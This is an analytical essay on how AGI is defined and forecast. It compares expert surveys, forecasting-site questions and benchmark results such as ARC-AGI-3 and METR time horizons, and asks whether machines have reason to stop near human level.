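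Respondents may pay little attention to details of a definition that should affect their forecasts. For a rival survey in 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from O*NET, the US government's occupational database, and the comparison was with workers in 2019. This is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' HLMI, because it leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks and machines need not be cheaper than workers. Yet the halfway date was 2060, almost exactly the date AI Impacts got for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. Leaving out the hardest tasks should have brought the date forward by years, unless researchers expect machines to master the last tenth almost immediately after the rest. More likely, many people read a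 definition of this kind, think "human-level AI", and give the date they already had in mind.

### What the researchers expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked AI researchers what would happen after HLMI, and their answers are the most direct evidence on whether they regard human level as an end point. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. The median estimates for a dramatic increase in the rate of technological progress were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty.

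The typical researcher thinks machines will probably become vastly better than people, but probably not within two years of HLMI. This fits neither the view that progress levels off at AGI nor the view that a singularity follows almost at once. The typical researcher also leaves a 40 per cent chance that machines will still not be vastly better a generation after HLMI. That is a lot of doubt, given that HLMI already requires machines to beat people at everything. Machines would presumably have been far ahead at many tasks for years before they beat people at the last one.

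Researchers gave higher odds to technological progress than to superhuman ability for both dates. Taken at face value, the medians suggest they think machines could transform technology without being vastly better than the people they replace. This is plausible, because a machine only as good as a human scientist could still speed up research if it were cheap enough to run millions of copies.

AI Impacts then asked respondents to judge the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further progress, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues conclude that, overall, the median participant didn't expect an intelligence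 explosion but took the possibility seriously.

These answers are better evidence of what people in the field believe than of what will happen. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Experts in training neural networks also have no special knowledge of how research speeds up when machines do it, which is partly a question for economists. Still, the results suggest that neither an abrupt singularity nor a permanent halt at human level is the consensus of the field.

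### Forecasts that somebody has to settle

A survey respondent never finds out whether a forecast about HLMI was right, since nobody has said who would check. Forecasting sites need questions with answers, and this pushes them towards concrete tests. The lower of two well-known thresholds, "weakly general" AI, comes from Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site. A single system has to:

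- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won silver at the Loebner Prize, an old competition for conversational programs
- get 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn to explore the whole of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

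Metaculus requires a single system so that nobody can pass by combining four specialised programs. The question closes when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by vote.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the higher threshold. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which the judges can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90 per cent on a broad exam with no subject below 75, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. On July 26, 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one.

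Neither set of tests includes doing a job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the higher threshold is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so a system that could do most remote work might fail the model car test. But a system could also pass every test and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. The date therefore isn't a forecast of AGI in either sense, although people often quote it as one.

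Fixed wording at least makes changes in opinion visible. Metaculus did not change its definition of the general system between 2023 and March 2026, so the wording can't explain the movements in its forecast. Grace and colleagues note that the forecast stood at 2039 in 2023. It fell to April 2030 by February 2025, then moved out to July 2032 by that August. In March 2026, a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki showed September 2032.

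Sites can show different headline dates for the same wording if they summarise the forecasts differently. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market on a play-money prediction site, copies the criteria of the higher threshold exactly and shows 2036. This is an expected date, a kind of average, while Metaculus reports a median. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the middle half of their probability between November 2027 and December 2041. That range extends less than five years before the median of July 2032 and more than nine years after it. A long tail of late dates pulls an average later than the median, so the two groups may not disagree.

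The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses an economic definition instead. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) that it asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes the threshold as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

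This definition settles most of what OpenAI's charter leaves open. It specifies the workers, the tasks, the share of those tasks, the cost and the date of the basket. It is also demanding, because a system has to succeed in every office profession, so one that could replace nine out of ten would not meet it.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Press reports and commentators tend to drop the "if", and it makes a difference. Treating the median answers as one person's opinion, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

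0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent. To reach 50 per cent overall, the conditional probability has to rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. The experts put 75 per cent at 2065, so the overall halfway date is somewhere around 2057.

The panel's answers on AI's importance suggest that these experts don't see AGI, defined this way, as what matters most. They rated AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, whose two highest levels are for technologies comparable with agriculture or with the rise of humans. On average the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach one of those levels by 2040. Their chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20 per cent, calculated by the same multiplication as before. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. But it implies that many of the experts think AI could match agriculture in importance before it can outperform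 a good professional in every office job.

The panel may be too cautious, at least in the short run. The institute also asked about METR's measure of the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Software is only one of the occupations in the AGI definition, so this doesn't refute the 2050 forecast, but it is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

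Forecasts of a panel's judgement can be misread. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best description. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, a critic objected that the institute had reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. Somebody certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30, even if they think "rapid" has no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute agreed to correct its description of the scenarios. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

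### Thresholds chosen for their consequences

Other forecasters start with the consequences and ask what AI would have to do to cause them. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. The industrial revolution raised the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, from roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. By analogy, Cotra counted software as transformative if it would raise growth tenfold again, from 2 or 3 per cent to 20 or 30, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable.

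Holden Karnofsky's version is PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", meaning AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI need not be able to run a restaurant or comfort a patient. Grace and colleagues list Cotra's median forecast as 2040, made in 2022, and Karnofsky's as 2060, made in 2021.

Like Mann's Economic Turing Test, both definitions measure ability, since Cotra assumes profitable use and Karnofsky asks only what the AI can do. Unlike Mann's test, they give most of the weight to the few activities that could speed up everything else, rather than weighting tasks by current wages.

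AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, narrows the basket further and replaces the single threshold with several milestones. The lowest main milestone is the automated coder, which AI reaches when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Human engineers might still be useful at that point, just less useful than the AI. A higher milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI, and it ranks below superintelligence.

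In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, and their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60 per cent.

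The group's favourite method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u₀, the automated coder needs u*, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

t = d × log₂((u* − 1) ÷ (u₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. Nobody knows exactly how much uplift an automated coder needs, but on this method raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift affects the date far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR experiment, as roughly its lowest plausible value, and starting there lengthens the wait to about 44 months. The 2028 date therefore relies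 heavily on estimates of how much AI already helps, some of which come from surveys of Anthropic's own staff.

With Kokotajlo's parameters, superintelligence arrives about one year after the automated coder. In a comparison of their models for the AI Futures Project, Lifland reports that the gap grows to 1.75 years when he substitutes his own value for one parameter, the rate at which AI gets better at choosing research directions. The group has since slowed its model somewhat to account for the time it takes to train new systems.

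In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of HLMI. Kokotajlo starts counting much earlier, when machines have mastered only software engineering, and still expects superintelligence sooner. He also places the threshold that matters well before machines can do most people's jobs, and expects the intelligence explosion to be well under way by the time they can do all of them.

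All the group's forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without any government slowing it down. A forecasting team called Sentinel makes a similar assumption, and also rules out catastrophes, but its median forecast is 2039 for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its members' estimates range from 2028 to 2050. Metaculus also has a question about the interval to superintelligence, but measures it from weakly general AI. Since that system may be far below an office worker in many respects, the interval includes much of the progress to human level as well as the progress beyond it.

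### How much of the difference is wording?

Most comparisons between these dates mix differences in the question with differences in who answered it. Sentinel expects superintelligence in 2039, before AI Impacts' respondents expect HLMI and before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI. Different definitions can't explain that order, because superintelligence is the highest of the three thresholds, so the groups must have different views about AI.

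Forecasts can vary widely depending on who is asked. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on American public opinion, cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median AI expert put HLMI at 2061 and the median non-expert, a reader of a news article about AI, put it at 2039. In GovAI's own survey, the American public put the chance of HLMI by 2026 at 50 per cent. Forecasters who volunteer for AI exercises may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, as 80,000 Hours suspects of those on public forecasting sites.

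Forecasts that use the same label can differ in both its definition and who was asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among participants in its previous exercise, twelve years earlier than the 2042 figure. The group defined HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work and the requirement to be cheaper. Its participants also joined because they were interested in AI forecasting. Readers can't tell from the two dates alone how much of the gap each difference explains.

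The news site Cybernews used an even lower bar in its October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it had trained on. About 22 per cent of respondents thought that AGI already existed, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. Only about 6 per cent thought that superintelligence existed. The sample is tiny, but most respondents who thought AGI already existed evidently didn't think superintelligence did.

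Converting forecasts to a common definition doesn't fully solve the problem either. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared well-known forecasters' predictions of when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that this definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

Only comparisons within a single survey isolate the effect of wording. In those comparisons, asking the same kind of researcher about occupations rather than tasks moved the forecast date by 56 to 104 years, more than the choice of respondents or eight years of progress in AI moved any of these forecasts. A later date in one row below therefore doesn't mean that its forecasters are more sceptical about AI than those in another.

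| Threshold | Definition | Median date | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AGI company would sooner lose all its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | One system passes tests of conversation, pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| HLMI, cognitive tasks only | Better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | 2025 |
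| General AI system | One system passes a hard Turing test, a broad exam, programming problems and model assembly | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task, with no slowdown or catastrophe | 2039 | 2026 |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | Would raise world economic growth tenfold if used wherever profitable | 2040 | 2022 |
| HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047, then 2042 | October 2023, December 2024 |
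| AGI, by panel majority | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 | 2019 |
| PASTA (Karnofsky) | Automates all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | 2060 | 2021 |
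| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116, then 2098 | October 2023, December 2024 |

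## Have today's systems already reached the economic threshold?

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that AGI already existed, though most forecasters still put it years away. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote the piece with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning and linguistics. Erika Johnson writes in the university's account that they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They look for evidence in three tiers. The first is roughly a Turing test, and in a 2025 experiment people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The second requires expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific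 breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues think the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't insist on the third because very few people reach it either.

Much of their argument removes requirements for general intelligence. They don't require a machine to do every cognitive task, since no single person can. They also reject profitability, speed and efficiency as tests, because general intelligence may produce these but they are not part of what it is. Their claim is therefore about generality, and a person can have general intelligence and still be a bad accountant. Somebody could accept the whole *Nature* argument and still deny that machines outperform people at most paid work.

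Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a looser claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Two other reports give different versions of OpenAI's definition of AGI, so their readers would have understood his claim very differently. The version in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) is systems that are generally smarter than humans, which doesn't mention work. The version in Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) is doing all economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's charter.

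Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* notes that Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that the word no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese news site. About a week earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, estimated that it was 80 per cent of the way there. Three executives of one company gave three different answers within ten days, so they were probably not applying a shared test.

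Shortly before Astra came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, denied the even bigger claim that the singularity has happened. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he lists ten things that an AI as good as the best human ought to be able to do, and counts "no more than two" that current systems can. This is a fair reply to that claim, but it is weaker against Brockman, because a machine could fail to match the best human at eight difficult things and still outperform ordinary professionals at most of their work.

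Todd's denial addresses the economic question more directly. When GPT-5.3 was new, Todd took OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and thought this was clearly untrue. Todd wrote that models were worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, at simple web navigation, and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. Some of this may already be out of date. OpenAI presents the use of ordinary software and websites as one of Astra's main advances, and Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access, found that it could work on one job for several days. But nearly all the impressive examples come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI, as the Huxiu essay points out, and OpenAI's video shortens one operation from 2 minutes 54 seconds to 15 seconds.

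Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a serious complaint for someone hoping for a new kind of mind, but an employer mostly wants the same work done faster.

### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The job benchmarks don't directly test whether a system can learn work outside the basket. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI tests, tries to measure something like this. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a system plays an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions and has to discover the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among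 those who completed each level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model is the same in both cases, but the harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains, is different. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra retains only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

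| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact and reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Retaining earlier conclusions mattered much more than the amount of reasoning before each move. The best run with memory intact also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

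OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

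Each side has a point, because the two harnesses suit different purposes. Somebody comparing models should use the common one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts the like-for-like improvement at 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Many reports, including The Next Web's own earlier coverage, had compared 99.9 with 7.8. Somebody who wants to know what a system can do at work should give more weight to 99.9, since no employer would choose to wipe a worker's memory after every action, and any developer can switch on the features that OpenAI used. Todd had argued that if the right scaffolding for an agent doesn't exist yet, then neither does AGI, but for these games, at least, that scaffolding now exists.

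Even the lower score may be better than an ordinary player's. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, though OpenAI has an interest in the result and its estimate may not cover the same games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and concedes that this expectation was wrong.

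ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had warned at the benchmark's launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it's hard to accuse it of changing its standard afterward. Other tests also suggest that skill at the games doesn't carry over consistently to paid work. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. On long pieces of knowledge work, Astra gained about 80 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 61 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. It lost about as much on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

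### Twelve hours or seventy minutes

METR's time horizons, which measure software tasks by how long they take humans, raise a similar problem of method. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one horizon for 50 per cent reliability and another for 80 per cent. According to Huxiu, a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability shrinks to 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Whether a system seems able to take over a long day's work or seems to need checking within a few hours therefore depends on the reliability required.

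The reason lies in the shape of the curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. With *h* for the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which a model reaches reliability *p* gives

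t = h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/b).

If *b* were very large, the model would succeed at nearly all tasks shorter than its horizon and fail at nearly all longer ones, so the two figures would be almost the same. A drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes implies that *b* is only about 0.6. On the same curve, the horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and about 20 seconds at 99 per cent.

The success rate that matters depends on whether someone can easily recognise a failure. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let a model try three times and keep whatever passes. If each attempt is independent and has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. A payroll clerk, however, has to send out the right wages the first time. Even 80 per cent reliability seems low for most jobs that people do without close supervision,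 so the 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to whether a machine could replace them.

However, the extrapolations to 90 and 99 per cent deserve little trust. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people about 2 minutes turned out to be almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so the estimate of "18 minutes at 90 per cent" could be several times too short or too long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so part of the rapid early growth in horizons required little extra ability.

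The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the statistical model. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. A later correction to the statistical model, which METR (2026) describes in a March post, cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth. These changes are large but much smaller than the tenfold effect of requiring 80 per cent reliability.

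*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer than when nobody will know for months whether a decision was right. These tasks resemble AI research more than bookkeeping, but many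 office jobs also involve decisions that can't be judged for months.

Data from inside the AI companies point the same way. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He argues that tasks a computer can mark tend to be tidier than real ones. His case rests mainly on OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and four months is a short time to establish a trend. Still, this is evidence about work that a company wanted done rather than tasks chosen because they were convenient to test.

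### What firms, revenues and jobs can show

OpenAI's definition is about what machines can do, which economic statistics measure only indirectly. A count of firms that use AI, such as the one in the US Census Bureau's business survey, shows how widely the technology has spread but not how much work it does. It includes both a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot and a company where AI agents keep the books. Huxiu reports that the European Central Bank found heavy users of AI more likely than other firms to add staff. This is evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing workers wholesale, but growing firms may simply be more likely both to hire and to buy new technology.

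Employment of young workers has moved in the opposite direction. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, it is 19 per cent lower than expected, according to the same essay. If AI is the cause, this is a large effect in a short time, but it would not require machines that outperform anyone at a whole job. If the total amount of work stayed the same, AI could make a fifth of junior employees unnecessary by taking over about a fifth of their hours. The figure also depends on what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and a hiring downturn that hit technology firms hardest would look similar.

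Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report about companies that are expanding their workforces again, some because of AI's costs and limitations. He sees this as part of a pattern in which employers boast of replacing people and later quietly rehire. The report is good evidence that some managers overestimated the technology. It is weaker evidence about today's best models, since employers based the layoffs on older ones, and the report also mentions economic uncertainty as a reason firms had held back on hiring.

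Revenue shows that customers will pay, which is harder to fake than a benchmark score, but what else it shows depends on who the customers are. Huxiu puts Microsoft's income from its partnership with OpenAI at about $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, of which $23 billion came from selling computing power. Most of that money therefore paid for the computing used to build and run AI, and it doesn't measure how much useful work the AI did. Low revenue wouldn't prove much either, because a machine that did a great deal of work very cheaply might earn little.

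National growth figures are the least informative evidence of whether today's systems have reached the threshold. Todd points out that growth stayed at about 2 per cent as electricity, computers and the internet arrived. Ordinary growth therefore doesn't rule out a very useful technology, or even one that could do most work but that firms haven't yet put to use.

Letting an AI run a business is a more direct test. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many new shops run by people also lose money. But paying rent on time is a basic task, and an AI that can't do it reliably seems unlikely to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

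Brockman's claim looks premature by the wording of OpenAI's charter, especially because the charter also counts physical work. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that leading models match professionals at most short, well-specified desk tasks, provided somebody checks the result. This would have sounded like AGI to many people ten years ago.

### Clear from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that people should stop using the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions, useful to point at from a distance but confusing close up. When every system was narrow, she says, "AGI" indicated something much more general, and it hardly mattered which definition a speaker had in mind. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so people using the term now think they are discussing the same thing when they aren't. She thinks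 it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

Toner is right about the confusion, and Brockman's briefing illustrates it. But a concept with unclear edges can still have clear cases. A chess program is not AGI by any definition in use, and a machine that could learn and do every job at least as well as a skilled person would meet all the economic definitions. An empty concept would have no such cases, so the people who spoke of AGI twenty years ago were making a real distinction, even if they couldn't have said exactly where it fell.

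Disagreement about what to measure is a more serious difficulty than uncertainty about how many tasks count as "most". The uncertainty will disappear if machines keep improving, but the disagreement may not. The test is flexible competence for Chen and his colleagues, efficient learning for ARC Prize, and paid work in OpenAI's charter. When people expected all abilities to improve together, they could assume that a machine would pass these tests at about the same time. Because real systems have such uneven abilities, a machine could pass one test years before another.

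The dispute over whether AGI has arrived is not reliable evidence either way. Huxiu's essay argues that the dispute shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a real crossing would end the argument. But someone who thinks AGI requires consciousness could still deny its arrival after machines had taken over all office work. Others argue that people would quarrel like this only if AGI were close, but people can disagree for centuries about events that never happen. The disagreement is better evidence of how people use the term than of what the machines can do. Whether today's systems have crossed the economic threshold depends on which tasks they can do, how reliably, and at what price.

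## Is there any reason for machines to stop near human level?

Every economic definition of AGI compares machines with people, so the threshold depends on how well people happen to do their jobs. If progress gets no harder just beyond that threshold, machines that reach it will probably pass it. Anyone who expects them to stop there needs to explain why machines would have the same limit as people.

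### Brains and computers

The human brain had to be made of living cells, run on the energy an animal could get from food, and be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal. Machines don't have these constraints. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but it would be an odd coincidence if that were also the highest level possible.

| | Human brain | Computer | Ratio |
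|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | About 200 firings a second at most | About 2 billion clock ticks a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | 75 metres a second or less | Up to 300 million metres a second (light) | 4 million |
| Volume | About 1.4 litres | As large as a building, or larger | No fixed limit |
| Power | About 20 watts | 1 gigawatt for a very large data centre | 50 million |

The firing rate and clock speed come from AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The nerve speed appears in Freethought Blogs' *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), a post that mocks the essay it quotes. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives a somewhat smaller ratio for signal speed of about two million.

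Signal speed also affects how large a thinking machine can usefully be. At 75 metres a second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a computer could be 600 kilometres wide with no more delay from end to end than a brain has. Its processors would go through four million cycles during that delay, though, so such a machine might work more like an organisation than a single mind.

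A data centre can draw as much power as 50 million brains, but if a machine needs a thousand times a brain's power to do the same work, the data centre can run only 50,000 such machines. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation.

All these ratios compare parts, and a mind with parts ten million times faster isn't necessarily ten million times faster overall. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running tens of billions of them at once. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, adds that the connections between neurons also process information and that neurons can learn without firing, so estimates that count only firing leave out much of what the brain does. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the companion site to the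 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers whether one neural operation might be equivalent to a thousand transistor operations. On the figures above, computers would still be ten thousand times faster. But a thousand is only a guess, and if Dettmers is right, the true number of transistor operations could be much larger.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) collects estimates of the computing needed to run a mind, which range from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ operations a second. The highest is for copying a brain in detail. The range is too wide to be much help in predicting when computers will match people, but it is still useful for judging whether physics would stop them there. The paper cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-litre, one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter could carry out about 10⁴⁰ operations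 a second, roughly 10¹⁵ times the highest estimate for the brain. Any ceiling at human level must therefore come from something other than the physics of computation, though nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer or how to turn so many operations into intelligence.

### Copying and shared experience

A machine no cleverer than one person could still do things that no person can. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve:

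| Advantage | What it allows | Human limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Models take in several books in seconds | Reading one book takes hours |
| Processing speed | More hardware lets a system think faster or follow more lines of thought at once | Nobody can speed up their neurons |
| Memory | Systems already memorise large parts of the internet | People forget most of what they read |
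| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer | A mind stays in one ageing brain |
| Exact copying | Owners can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned | Every child starts from the beginning |
| Sharing of experience | Many copies can pool what they learn | Speech and writing are slow and lose detail |

Copying may be the most important of these advantages for the economy. Gubrud expected it to save twenty years of education. Sotala cites estimates that raising an American child to 18 costs between $216,000 and $252,000, while a second copy of a trained machine needs only the hardware to run on. Bostrom writes that each copy can start "fully‐fledged", with all the knowledge of its predecessors.

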